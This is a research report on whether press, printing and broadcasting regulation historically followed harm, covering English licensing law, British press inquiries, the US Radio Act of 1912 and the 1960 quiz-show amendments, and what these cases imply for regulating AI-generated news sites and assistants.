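# Whether press and broadcasting regulation followed harm, and what that implies for AI-generated news

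## What is being asked, and what counts as regulation following harm

Press and broadcasting regulation consists of the laws and industry codes that determine who may publish news and who is responsible when it causes harm. European authorities were regulating printers within about fifty years of Gutenberg's press, and governments began regulating radio in the early twentieth century. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a website has been able to fill it with passable news articles that no reporter wrote. Legislators now have to decide what rules, if any, should apply to such articles.

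One historical argument in that debate is that governments regulated newspapers and radio only after these had done damage. VideoAge International, a television trade magazine, repeats a related claim using figures from a *New York Times* chart. According to those figures, American regulation arrived 60 years after the railways, 20 years after radio, five years after television and four years after nuclear energy, the quickest case.

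Politicians who accept this history tend to want to regulate sooner. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that Congress had failed on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and risks become real", according to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Senator Maria Cantwell has drawn the same lesson about children and AI companions, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank sceptical of the argument, traces the argument's spread to the arrival of ChatGPT.

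Others take the opposite lesson from the past. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, compared governments that overregulate AI to the calligraphers whose opposition delayed printing in the Middle East by almost two centuries (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). FIRE, an American free-speech group, sees little need for new rules because defamation, fraud and forgery laws already apply whatever tool a deceiver uses.

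Legislators could draw either of two lessons from the claim that press rules always came late. They could treat the delay as normal and wait for evidence of harm from automated news, or they could resolve to act sooner this time. The history supports neither lesson if the claim is false.

### Reactive and anticipatory rules

Here, a rule is reactive if legislators adopt it after a medium has done documented harm in their own country and cite that harm as their justification. A rule is anticipatory if they adopt it before any such harm, based on a forecast, existing legal doctrine or reports from another country. A rule's trigger is the event its makers named as their reason for acting.

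The definition of a reactive rule contains a test of timing and a test of reasons, and a rule can pass one and fail the other. If a government taxes newspapers after years of libels, but only to raise money, the tax is neither reactive nor anticipatory. The test of reasons depends on what people said at the time, which was not always candid. In November 1660 a group of English printers asked the king for a company of their own, saying this was the only way to prevent seditious and heretical books. According to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright, their actual grievance was publishers' and booksellers' hold over the existing company.

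A gap between an invention and the first rule about it does not show whether harm occurred in between. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and that the urge to legislate usually exceeds its justification. He can agree with VideoAge International that rules follow the technology while denying that they follow harm.

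Some writers use these terms differently. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, calls the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order reactive because they focus on reducing measurable risks, and he wants proactive measures that would build trust in the media. Under the definitions above, much of the AI Act is anticipatory because it rests on forecasts of harm.

### Whose harm, where, and which rule

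Even with the definitions fixed, whether a given law counts as following harm can depend on three questions. One is whose harm counts. In the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, the English Parliament blamed "the general licentiousnes of the late times", meaning the civil wars and the republic that followed, for a run of heretical and treasonable pamphlets. It complained of dishonour to God, danger to the peace and disaffection towards the king, but did not mention harm to readers or to people the pamphlets had defamed. Private persons appear only later in the Act, where Parliament banned matter tending to the scandal of the Church, the government or any "particular person".

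The 1662 Act therefore counts as reactive if harm includes injuries to the state, since Parliament gave past printing as its reason. The preamble mentions no harm to readers or the defamed, so it contains no trigger under a definition limited to them. It is also debatable whether disaffection towards a king is a harm or just opposition.

The harm that regulation addresses can also be harm to competitors. When British broadcasting was about to start in 1922, its planners thought it only fair to newspapers and news agencies to restrict the new service's news rather severely, because it would have no rival on the air. Radio Broadcast, an American magazine of the period, reported this reasoning. The restriction was a response to expected harm to other businesses.

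The same episode raises the question of harm abroad. On 4 May 1922 the Postmaster General, Frederick Kellaway, told the House of Commons that the unregulated building of transmitters in the United States had produced "chaos". He meant stations interfering with one another, not false news. He said "We fortunately have avoided that difficulty" and announced that Britain would allow a limited number of stations, at limited power, run only by British makers of wireless equipment. He also said there would be regulations on the classes of news they could carry. Hansard (1922), the official record of debates, shows that one member immediately asked who the censor would be.

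This report classes Kellaway's scheme as anticipatory because it responded to interference in America. The historical claim is about whether governments wait for harm, and a government that acts on another country's trouble has not waited for its own. The scheme would be reactive if harm abroad counted as a trigger. Websites make the distinction harder to draw, since a site run from one country can mislead readers in many others. In those cases, it is sensible to locate the harm where the injured people are rather than where the server is.

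Whether regulation followed harm also depends on whether we count the first rules for a medium or their later reforms. In July 1922, when asked what gave him the power to license broadcasters, Kellaway cited the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 (Hansard, 1922). That law was 18 years old, and broadcasting in Britain had barely begun. But a month earlier he had introduced a bill to amend the same Act, partly in the light of experience and partly because nobody in 1904 had thought of wireless in aircraft. He cited the American chaos again in that debate (Hansard, 1922). An anticipatory rule can therefore be amended later in response to events.

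The 20-year figure for American radio depends heavily on this choice. If the period ends with the Federal Radio Commission of 1927, it must start around 1907, well before regular broadcasting. If it starts in 1920, when regular broadcasting took hold, the gap is seven years. If the first rule is instead the Radio Act of 1912, which already required a federal licence for transmitters, regulation came eight years before regular broadcasting.

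The problem also arises over the longer history of British newspapers. After journalists hacked people's phones, Lord Justice Leveson held a public inquiry into the press and reported in November 2012. Critics saw it as the latest in a long series of ineffective interventions, according to The Political Quarterly, and *The history of press inquiries* describes repeated inquiries that brought no lasting change in how the press behaves. If the history starts with these inquiries, rules seem to follow scandals, but in 1662 the press already needed permission to print.

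Both starting points bias the result. Legislators rarely reopen a settled law unless somebody has complained, so counting reforms makes regulation look more reactive. Counting first rules makes it look more anticipatory wherever an old statute happened to cover a new medium. It is therefore safer to score first rules and reforms separately.

### The families of mechanism

Licensing requires people to get official permission to print, publish or broadcast, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. In its strictest form it is also a prior restraint, a legal bar that applies before publication. Under the 1662 Act, for example, an official had to approve each book before a printer could print it. Dickinson explains that the English Crown wanted this power because many copies of a seditious pamphlet might already be in circulation by the time officials traced it.

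Registration is a duty to tell an authority who is publishing, and the authority cannot refuse registration because of content. The 1662 Act had a similar requirement. Anyone who set up a press had to notify the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, or forfeit five pounds. But Parliament also capped the number of master printers at twenty, so notice alone did not entitle anyone to print.

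Under a system of liability after publication, people are free to publish, but a court can punish them or award damages afterwards. If liability is strict, publishers are liable for a harmful statement however careful they were. A fault standard also requires the claimant to prove some degree of carelessness or knowledge. Some legal systems make a named person, the responsible editor, legally liable for everything a periodical prints.

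Disclosure rules require a publisher to tell readers something about what they are reading, such as who printed it or whether a machine wrote it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes journalists' use of AI as largely outside explicit regulation. That is truer of newsrooms with editors than of sites without them, because the EU's AI Act requires a notice on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

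Self-regulation means a code and a complaints body that publishers run themselves, with or without legal backing. It is often less voluntary than it looks. American comics publishers set up the Comics Code Authority in 1954, after Senate hearings on juvenile delinquency, and Dickinson attributes this to the threat of government regulation.

### Three kinds of automated news

How well any of these mechanisms fits depends on whether a person checks the software's output before readers see it. In a newsroom that uses AI under an editor, someone does. *The New York Times* is one example. Its policy requires disclosure of AI-generated content, according to *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If such a paper prints a falsehood, its editor and the company can already be held legally responsible.

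That editor's role can become very small. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person was producing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, including any checking. Articles published under a newspaper's masthead may also be machine-written. Ansari and colleagues ran three detection programs on more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, and counted an article as machine-written only if at least two programs flagged it. The share of machine-written articles in local papers' opinion pages rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. The programs cannot show whether an editor read the articles.

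A different kind of publisher puts generated articles online without anyone reading them first. The South Florida Standard, which Payne (2026) investigated in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*, appears to be one. It ran about three stories a day, seven days a week. Its listed editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, did not exist. The site's operators had given her and her colleagues generated headshots and biographies, and had used AI to recycle other outlets' articles. They said they had not meant to plagiarise. Payne found it hard to establish who the operators were, which makes it difficult in practice to enforce any rule that needs a defendant.

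*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data, had counted 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard applies the label only to sites that carry a significant share of AI-generated content, fail to disclose it, and present the articles as human work. This definition is narrower than the category meant here, because it excludes sites that disclose their use of AI but publish articles without anyone reading or approving them first.

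An established news outlet can also become such a site. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company, Brown Brothers Media, that bought legitimate news sites and converted them into AI content farms. Within two weeks of this journalistic investigation, the company had halted publication, at least for the time being (Harrison Dupré and Christian, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, 2026).

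An assistant or search summary composes an answer for each user, as ChatGPT does when someone asks about the day's events and Google does when it places a generated overview above its search results. There is no edition for an editor to approve, and two people who ask the same question may read different text. Abiri would group these systems with search engines and social media as digital media platforms, although they generate their own text and a search engine's list of links points to text by other people.

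The main subjects here are unread sites and assistants. Both are automated news publishers, meaning services that generate news text and show it to the public without a person approving each item. Classifying them is separate from judging how much harm they have done or whether any of the older mechanisms would work on them.

There are three competing accounts of how press and broadcasting regulation arose. The first is that regulation followed harm, which is what legislators usually have in mind when they talk about AI. The second is that control came before a medium had hurt anyone. The third is that regulation served governments and established firms. Cinar (2025) takes a view close to the third in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, a study of English printing law.

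## The case that regulation followed harm

The best evidence for the first account comes from Britain. Between 1947 and 2012 British governments set up seven inquiries that dealt with the press. Lord Justice Leveson, who led the last of them, described the pattern in his report as "the wheels of history moving in concentric circles". Harker, Street and Cross (2016), in *Moving in concentric circles*, call it the policy cycle. It begins when the public loses patience with how newspapers behave and the government appoints an inquiry, which recommends stricter controls. Publishers respond by setting up or strengthening a complaints body, but they do less than the inquiry asked. Journalists behave better for a while, then return to their old habits once politicians have moved on, and the complaints body is too weak to stop them. Ten to fifteen years after the last inquiry, the government appoints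 another.

If Leveson was right, every tightening of the British rules since the Second World War was a reaction to something newspapers had done. The pattern also appeared before the war. In the 1920s and 1930s popular papers competed hard for readers, and some employed "picture snatchers" to get photographs of people caught up in murders by whatever means they could. Papers also treated divorce hearings as entertainment until the Judicial Proceedings Act of 1926 banned full reports of them. O'Malley, in *Seventy years and counting*, treats that Act as a direct result of the papers' behaviour. On that account, the Act not only came after the behaviour but was passed because of it.

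Soon afterwards, in 1938, a research group called Political and Economic Planning proposed a voluntary press tribunal as a general system for handling complaints. Leveson believed the government had appointed this group, but Harker and colleagues point out that it described itself as independent and non-party. The war then halted the proposal.

### The inquiries as Leveson told them

In 1946 the National Union of Journalists called for an inquiry into who owned the newspapers, and on 29 October the House of Commons voted for one. Leveson acknowledged that ownership was the main complaint, but also saw public disgust at the return of inaccuracy, bias and intrusion after wartime controls ended. In 1949 the royal commission, chaired by the Oxford academic Sir William Ross, rejected state regulation and recommended that the industry create a General Council of the Press. The council would hear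 complaints and build up a code of conduct, and about a fifth of its members, including the chairman, would come from outside the industry.

Publishers spent the next three years arguing about it. In November 1952 a Labour MP, C. J. Simmons, introduced a private member's bill (one without government sponsorship) to create a press council by law. Publishers then quickly agreed to set up their own, which began work in 1953. It had no outside members and normally heard complaints only from people directly affected by a story. Bingham's *No more reports, please* quotes letters showing how little some owners feared such a council. Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the Express newspapers and opposed regulation, noticed in December 1950 that the proposed council could not impose penalties, and called it "innocuous". He later advised his staff to settle the matter while the Conservatives were in office.

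A second royal commission, under the former attorney general Lord Shawcross, reported in 1962. It criticised the council for ignoring much of what Ross had recommended and urged the government to legislate if the council did not reform by a set deadline. Publishers acted faster this time. In 1963 they renamed the body the Press Council, appointed a retired judge as chairman and gave a fifth of its seats to outsiders. These changes did not stop newspapers from paying witnesses in the Moors murders trial in 1966.

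The next inquiry followed a private member's bill on privacy by Brian Walden, another Labour MP. Sir Kenneth Younger's committee reported in July 1972. It recommended that outsiders hold half the council's seats, that newspapers print rulings against them as prominently as the original story, and that the council turn its privacy rulings into a code. The council raised the number of outsiders to ten, still half the number of industry members, and dropped the other two proposals. In 1977 a third royal commission, chaired by Professor Oliver McGregor, again asked for equal numbers of outsiders and industry members and a written code. The council refused to write a code and openly rejected five of the commission's twelve proposals for reforming the council.

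The 1980s fit the cycle most easily. *The Sun* paid record libel damages to the singer Elton John in 1987, and the following year papers pursued the television presenter Russell Harty through his last illness. *The Sun*'s coverage of Liverpool supporters after the Hillsborough stadium disaster in 1989 caused lasting anger. That December a Home Office minister, David Mellor, said the press was drinking in the "last chance saloon".

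David Calcutt, a barrister, chaired a committee on privacy that reported in June 1990. It recommended abolishing the Press Council and giving a new body, the Press Complaints Commission, 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. If the commission failed, the committee said, Parliament should replace it with a statutory tribunal that could award compensation and impose prior restraint. The commission opened in January 1991, but the industry wrote its code and the commission's chairman appointed its members, both against Calcutt's advice. In a second report, in January 1993, Calcutt judged that the commission had failed and called for the tribunal and for a right to sue over invasions of privacy. Ministers did not respond until July 1995, when they rejected both proposals.

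The best evidence of relapse comes from the years after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. No inquiry followed, but public anger pushed editors to tighten their code from January 1998. Lord Smith, the minister responsible at the time, told the Leveson Inquiry that press conduct towards children and over intrusive photography improved for two or three years and then slipped badly. This is one politician's recollection about 14 years later, but he was describing specific changes he had negotiated.

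On 5 July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a missing schoolgirl who had been murdered. Within a week the prime minister, David Cameron, announced the inquiry that Leveson would lead. Leveson was to examine the culture, practices and ethics of the press, its dealings with politicians and the police, and whether anyone had failed to act on earlier warnings. He recommended an independent regulator and a separate body, established by law, to check that the regulator met the required standards.

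The government created the body that approves press regulators by royal charter in October 2013. Only one regulator, IMPRESS, has won its approval, according to Street, Harker and Cross in *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation*. Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which does not meet Leveson's terms, while *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints in-house. In 2024 Parliament repealed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which would have given publishers a financial incentive to join an approved regulator. No government had brought the section into force.

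### What ministers told each other

Leveson based his history mainly on published reports, witnesses and the work of earlier critics of the press. Harker and colleagues wanted to know what ministers had said in private, so they searched the Cabinet papers and Hansard for each inquiry and its chairman. They also searched the parliamentary indexes from 1944 to 1997 for private members' bills on the press, and compared each bill with the inquiry closest in time. The Cabinet papers on the two Calcutt reports were still closed, so they relied on interviews and on evidence that former ministers gave to Leveson about two decades later. Their test is therefore more reliable for the years before 1977.

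It found that until 1977 the inquiries were more about who owned newspapers than about how journalists behaved. The table below summarizes the triggers and terms of reference listed in its annex.

| Inquiry | Trigger | What it was asked to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Ross, 1947–49 | Concern about ownership; pressure from the journalists' union and the Labour Party | Control, management and ownership, with the aim of free expression and accurate news |
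| Shawcross, 1961–62 | Closure of 17 daily and Sunday papers since 1949; growing concentration of ownership | Costs, efficiency and advertising revenue, and whether they reduced the variety of papers |
| Younger, 1970–72 | Walden's privacy bill | Whether people and businesses needed more legal protection from intrusion; no mention of the press |
| McGregor, 1974–77 | Closure of a printing plant in Glasgow and fear of further closures; some concern about privacy | Independence, diversity and editorial standards, mostly through economics, labour relations and ownership; also the Press Council |
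| Calcutt, 1989–90 | Support in Parliament for bills on privacy and a right of reply | How to protect privacy from the press |
| Calcutt, 1992–93 | Government request for a review after 18 months | Whether self-regulation was working or needed a basis in law |

In July 1946 Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, assured the Cabinet that he did not expect the first inquiry to lead to legislation. He thought publicity alone would end undesirable practices. Some colleagues feared that newspapers would call the inquiry an attack on their freedom, and that this would help what one called "a handful of rich men opposed to our economic policy". The inquiry's terms of reference mentioned accuracy but not privacy or ethics.

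In 1961 ministers worried about a proposed takeover of Odhams Press, a large publisher. They chose a small commission with narrow terms, partly because a wider one might "extend embarrassingly into the whole working of the capitalist system". The commission, led by Shawcross, wrote that it was not concerned with the performance of the press or with general ethical questions.

Leveson and his critics read one sentence from that commission in opposite ways. Shawcross wrote that if the press had carried out the recommendations of 1949, much of his own inquiry might have been unnecessary. Leveson quoted this, in a passage about falling standards, as a sign that publishers had ignored the lessons of the first inquiry. Harker and colleagues point out that, in context, Shawcross was complaining that the council had done no research into the economics of the industry, when such research might have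 given warning of the closures. He thought the council had spent almost all its time on professional standards, which it must have neglected for the cycle to hold.

The Younger Committee is a more awkward case for both sides. In January 1970 ministers discussed how to defeat Walden's bill, which would have created a general right to privacy, and the prime minister was ready to have members of the government vote against it. Ministers offered the bill's supporters the committee as a consolation. The committee received only 27 complaints about the press, though that was more than it received about anything else, and its survey found no clear evidence that people saw newspapers as the main threat to privacy. But members of Parliament had supported the bill partly because of how newspapers were behaving, so journalists' conduct was one cause of the committee even though ministers had other motives.

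The McGregor Commission is also a less clear-cut case than the main finding suggests. Cabinet discussions in 1974 dwelt on jobs at the Glasgow plant, and the first mention of an inquiry was in a memorandum about trade union law. But the annex lists harmful intrusions into privacy among the commission's triggers, and the commission's terms of reference covered the Press Council.

A defender of the first account could reply that fewer owners and fewer newspapers also harm readers. The Shawcross Commission recommended controls on newspaper mergers after 17 papers had closed and a large takeover had alarmed Parliament, which enacted the controls in the Monopolies and Mergers Act of 1965. They are arguably the most clearly reactive rules to come from any of the royal commissions. But the harm came from selling and closing newspapers rather than from anything they printed. The Act is therefore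 not a precedent for regulating harm from false or intrusive stories, which is what people usually mean when they cite press history in debates about AI.

### What is left of the cycle

Governments began setting up inquiries mainly because of what journalists had done only in 1989. Also, only two of the six gaps between inquiries fall within the claimed ten to fifteen years. Counting from the start of each inquiry, the gaps are 14, 9, 4, 15, 3 and 19 years.

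For the period before the 1990s, there is little evidence of a cycle in which press standards rose after each reform and then fell, because nobody measured them. Calcutt's first committee admitted that it had no evidence that press behaviour had worsened over time. The MediaWise Trust, a witness to the Leveson Inquiry, objected to the image of a circle on different grounds. It thought that demands for reform had grown steadily more forceful and publishers more stubborn.

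The claim that reform was weak holds up best. After each inquiry from Ross to Calcutt's first, the industry adopted less than the inquiry had recommended, whatever had prompted it. Who was to blame is less certain. Leveson mostly blamed publishers. Harker and colleagues found that governments had often wanted a modest outcome from the start, as Morrison did, and that an inquiry was a convenient way to contain an argument. By 2025 the same three scholars gave more weight to the role of publishers, concluding that the power of the press to resist change and intimidate politicians mattered as much as any weakness in the inquiries.

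The cycle also covers only reforms, so it cannot show whether the first rules for newspapers followed harm. Press licensing had begun and ended long before the royal commission of 1949, and Parliament taxed newspapers until the middle of the nineteenth century. Bingham's statement that the press "was not regulated" until the commission is therefore true only if regulation means a general body to hear complaints.

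### The *Titanic* and the Radio Act of 1912

American radio seems to offer a simpler case. The *Titanic* sank early on 15 April 1912, and a radio law followed in August. When news of the sinking reached the coast, wireless operators there began sending and receiving without regard for one another, and newspapers pieced together reports from fragments of the messages. Sixteen hours after the ship sank, one newspaper reported that it was steaming towards Halifax. President Taft, whose military aide was on board, went through about a hundred messages without finding reliable news of him.

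On 16 April Taft met military officers, cabinet members and lawyers for the wireless companies at the White House. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) reported that everyone there agreed the chaos was a national disgrace, and that the disaster had overwhelmed the opponents of regulation. Taft signed the Radio Act on 13 August, which required licences for most transmitters and their operators.

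However, the rule was older than the disaster. The same newspaper article mentions that officials had arranged the White House meeting some time before, that the Senate had ratified an international wireless treaty about two weeks earlier, and that several radio bills were already before Congress. White, in *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*, dates the ratification to 3 April, 12 days before the sinking. American delegates had signed the treaty in Berlin in 1906, and the official purpose of the Radio Act was to carry it out. A House committee held a hearing on one of the bills, H.R. 15357, on 18 April. The senators investigating the sinking recommended S. 6412, the bill that became the Act, but according to their report, *United States Senate Inquiry*, the full Senate had already passed it.

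Some of the wording of the Act of 1912 had already appeared in a bill drafted in 1905. Howeth (1963) reprints both texts in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. The bill opens by forbidding a person or corporation to "use or operate any apparatus for wireless telegraphy" in commerce between the states. The Act begins with almost the same words but has "radio communication" in place of "wireless telegraphy".

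Commercial opposition had held up such proposals for years. John Griggs, a lawyer for the Marconi company, had repeatedly persuaded the Senate not to ratify the treaty. He lost the vote before the *Titanic* sank, although the *Herald* credited the disaster with ending his resistance. White notes that the newspaper ran its own wireless station on the coast and would have gained from fewer amateurs on the air. Congress was considering a law for other reasons, though the disaster may have made it stricter or sped it up.

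The US Radio Act of 1912 partly supports the view that regulation followed harm. Before it passed, the Commissioner of Navigation had complained in his annual report that amateurs could obstruct official messages and that someone had faked a distress call from a passenger ship. The Act was only partly a reaction to such harms, because its drafters also had a treaty to carry out, and it was prompted by years of interference rather than by the sinking of the Titanic that April.

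Congress made other rules for radio at sea because radio had been useful. The wreck of the liner *Republic* in 1909, in which a wireless call saved 1,200 lives, prompted the first American radio law in 1910, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *June 1910*. That law required larger passenger ships to carry a wireless set and a trained operator. In July 1912 Congress extended it to more vessels. It also provided for a second operator and a constant watch for distress calls, according to the text in *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931). Both laws followed shipwrecks, so a list of disasters and the laws that came after them would include both as regulation following harm, even though radio had not caused either wreck.

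### The quiz shows and the amendments of 1960

The American quiz-show scandal fits the first account more closely than any case so far. In the 1950s producers and sponsors rigged popular television quizzes to make them more exciting. This was dishonest but, as the US Capitol Visitor Center notes, not illegal. On 2 November 1959 Charles Van Doren, a famous contestant on *Twenty One*, admitted to a House subcommittee that he had received the questions and answers in advance. Ten months later, on 13 September 1960, Congress amended the Communications Act.

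The new section 509 made it a crime to deceive the audience of a broadcast contest by secretly helping a contestant, persuading one to hold back, or fixing the outcome in any other way. It was also a crime to knowingly take part in broadcasting such a programme. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Section 508, also new, dealt with another scandal of the period, secret payments to get material on the air. It required employees and producers to disclose such payments before the broadcast, so that the station could tell listeners about them.

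The contest rule forbids the named harm, deceiving viewers, which had already happened on American television. But only part of the statute was a response to it. The US Congress' *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960) also changed how the Federal Communications Commission handled licence applications and limited payments between rival applicants for the same frequency. Sponsors can attach such changes to a bill that Congress is likely to pass anyway.

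It is also unclear how much of the new law regulators needed. The *Report on Deceptive Practices in the Broadcast Media* (1959) concluded that the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission already appeared to have enough power to stop most or all of the practices that had come to light. On this view, regulators had failed to use existing law, and Congress passed a new one because people were angry about that failure. FIRE similarly argues that existing laws already cover AI deception. The case for section 509 is that it named the offence and made individuals criminally liable for it.

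The Act also reformed an existing licensing system, so the quiz show case can illustrate how legislators extend control after a scandal, but not why they began to control broadcasting.

### How harm would produce rules

The usual explanation for why legislators wait for harm before regulating is that publishers can hurt politicians who threaten them, so politicians ordinarily leave them alone. When a scandal draws public attention, doing nothing briefly becomes riskier for politicians than fighting the press.

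Politicians have confirmed the first part. John Major, prime minister when the government rejected Calcutt's second report, told Leveson he had feared that newspapers' hostility to a privacy law would extend to other policies. O'Malley adds that Labour dropped its promise of a legal right of reply in the 1990s because it wanted newspapers' support. Testimony also supports the short window. When Lord Smith was seeking changes after Diana's death, the chairman of the Press Complaints Commission asked him to keep up the pressure from outside because it helped him with the editors.

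But attention does not closely track the amount of harm. Journalists hacked Milly Dowler's phone in 2002, and the inquiry came in 2011. By then evidence had been mounting that the *News of the World* had hacked hundreds of people, including politicians and celebrities, but the government acted only when the public learned that one of the victims was a murdered child. Harker and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan of when British politicians appoint inquiries on other subjects. He found that the severity of a problem was rarely the main reason, and that media coverage and the wish to deflect blame mattered more. When the problem is in the press, the coverage comes from rival news organisations, which have their own reasons to expose a competitor or keep quiet.

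Public attention is also not enough to produce a rule. Cameron had promised to adopt Leveson's recommendations unless they were "bonkers", and 58 per cent of people in a YouGov poll supported them after Leveson reported. But Cameron opposed a law to support the new regulator as soon as the report appeared, and most large publishers stayed outside the approved system. In 1952, Simmons's bill prompted publishers to act within months without any great scandal. They seem to have responded to a believable threat of legislation, and a scandal is only one way to make such a threat believable.

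American broadcasters resisted regulation less in 1959. Robert Kintner, the president of NBC, proposed making it a crime to take part knowingly in a rigged contest. He may have wanted to put the blame on the producers, since he maintained that NBC had known nothing. But broadcasters also depended on licences that the government could refuse to renew, and the 1960 Act allowed it to grant individual stations shorter ones. British newspapers needed no licence, which may be partly why they could hold out against seven inquiries.

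## The case that control came first

American television stations needed a federal licence from the start, because Congress had already required one for radio. People who think control comes first see this as typical. They argue that authorities rarely wait for a new medium to cause harm, because they can extend the rules for an older one. The best evidence comes from English printing and from British radio in 1922. In both cases, the power to control the medium existed before the medium did, but the reasons officials gave for using that power are open to challenge.

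### A rule older than the press

The English Church began to require approval for religious books about four decades before Gutenberg started printing. *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies* (Harvey, 2005) traces the rule to the Church's campaign against the Lollards. These followers of the theologian John Wyclif spread his teaching through handwritten books and an English translation of the Bible. In 1401 Parliament gave bishops the power to arrest people who wrote heretical books and, if they refused to recant, to hand them over to be burned.

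In 1407 Thomas Arundel, the archbishop of Canterbury, presided over a Church council whose rules became known as the Constitutions of Oxford. One rule covered any work on divinity by Wyclif or by anyone writing in his time or later. Nobody in the province of Canterbury could read such a work until one of the two universities, or at least twelve examiners chosen by that university, had approved it unanimously and the archbishop had agreed. Stationers could then copy it for sale, and the university kept the original. Another rule forbade people to translate scripture into English on their own authority, or to read a recent translation that the Church had not approved.

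Arundel cannot have had printing in mind, because Gutenberg began printing around 1450 and William Caxton set up the first press in England in 1476. When churchmen later demanded to see printed books before sale, they relied on the Constitutions and the heresy statutes rather than on a new law. Because the rule came from existing doctrine, it counts as anticipatory for print under the definitions used here.

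But the Church was slow to use it. For several decades nobody directly controlled what English printers published, and a statute of 1484 even allowed foreigners to import and sell printed books freely. The earliest licence for a printed book that Harvey mentions dates from 1514, three years before Luther's theses, when the Bishop of London stated at the end of a devotional work that he had read and approved it. This is weak evidence that control came first, because the printer may have wanted a bishop's recommendation to help sales, and one printed approval does not show that every printer had to get one.

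Firmer evidence comes from the 1520s, when Lutheran books were arriving from the Continent. In October 1524 Cuthbert Tunstall, the Bishop of London, summoned the city's booksellers and ordered them to show newly imported books to a senior churchman before selling them. In October 1526 he and his officials called in 31 booksellers and extended the order to books printed in England. Between these two meetings the Church summoned a printer, Thomas Berthelet, over three works by Erasmus. It admonished him only for failing to submit the books first, and nobody accused him of heresy.

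### From the bishops to Parliament

Henry VIII moved this control from the Church to the Crown. In a proclamation of 16 November 1538, which he amended in his own hand, he complained that "naughty printed books" and wrong teaching had spread "sinister opinions" in England. The proclamation banned importing books in English without a royal licence. To print any book in English, printers needed permission from the Privy Council or someone the king appointed. Bibles with notes or prologues needed a separate inspection. A translation had to name its translator, or the printer would answer for it.

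Later governments changed the licensers several times, and by the 1580s the Star Chamber, a royal court, regulated printing by decree. Parliament abolished that court in July 1641, and for almost two years printers could publish more or less what they liked. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008), the Stationers' Company then petitioned Parliament to restore order, and its arguments probably carried weight because Parliament's own attempts to control the press had failed.

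Parliament passed *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* on 14 June 1643. In the preamble, members complained of "great late abuses" by people printing "false, forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous" papers, and conceded that their earlier orders had had "little or no effect". The ordinance required a licenser appointed by either House to approve every book, pamphlet or paper before anyone printed or sold it. The printer had to enter it in the Stationers' register and put his name on it. Searchers could break open doors, destroy unlicensed presses and arrest authors as well as printers.

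The ordinance lapsed with the return of the monarchy, because no king had ever agreed to it. In July 1660, before a replacement had passed, Charles II's Privy Council banned all printed news except in two publications by one journalist, Henry Muddiman. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, also quotes a message that the king sent to the Commons in May 1662, while a committee was considering a new printing bill. In the message, the king described the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" as a great cause of the recent rebellion. The bill became law nine days later.

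The Licensing of the Press Act 1662 divided the work of approving books by subject. Senior judges licensed law books, a secretary of state licensed history and politics, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. Almost everything else went to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, or to the universities for books printed there. The licenser had to certify that a book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners, and the printer had to reproduce the licence at the front. Printers also had to name themselves on everything they printed, and to name the author if the licenser asked. Parliament passed the Act for two years, but renewals kept it in force, with one gap, until 1695.

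### Whether the controls worked, and what they were for

Harvey, a New Zealand judge, describes the Tudor and early Stuart attempts to regulate printing as improvised, inconsistent, opportunistic and ineffective. He knows of only one inquiry under the order of 1526, into Robert Wyer, a printer who admitted that he had known about the order and had printed an unlicensed book anyway. Imports were even harder to stop. In 1528 a London stationer had 1,500 copies of William Tyndale's English New Testament printed in Antwerp and brought in 500 of them. In 1546 Henry VIII ordered printers to send the first copy of each book to the mayor and hold back the rest for two days, but the order lasted only a few months.

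Harvey's explanation is that the rules suited handwritten books. Scribes worked slowly, and many of London's book makers and sellers kept shops in one small lane near St Paul's Cathedral, where officials could watch them. A printer could produce hundreds of copies before an official had seen one, and could move his press. Parliament had the same difficulty in 1643, when it complained that so many private presses had been set up "in corners" that nobody could find them all. Harvey concludes that lawmakers should understand how a technology works before they regulate it. He thinks the authorities began to do so only in 1637, when a Star Chamber decree limited the making of presses and type.

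The claim that control came first is about timing, so the failure of enforcement narrows it but does not refute it. A written requirement existed before the press did, but the first recorded attempts to impose it on English printers came about fifty years after Caxton set up shop, when Lutheran books had already given the bishops a reason to try.

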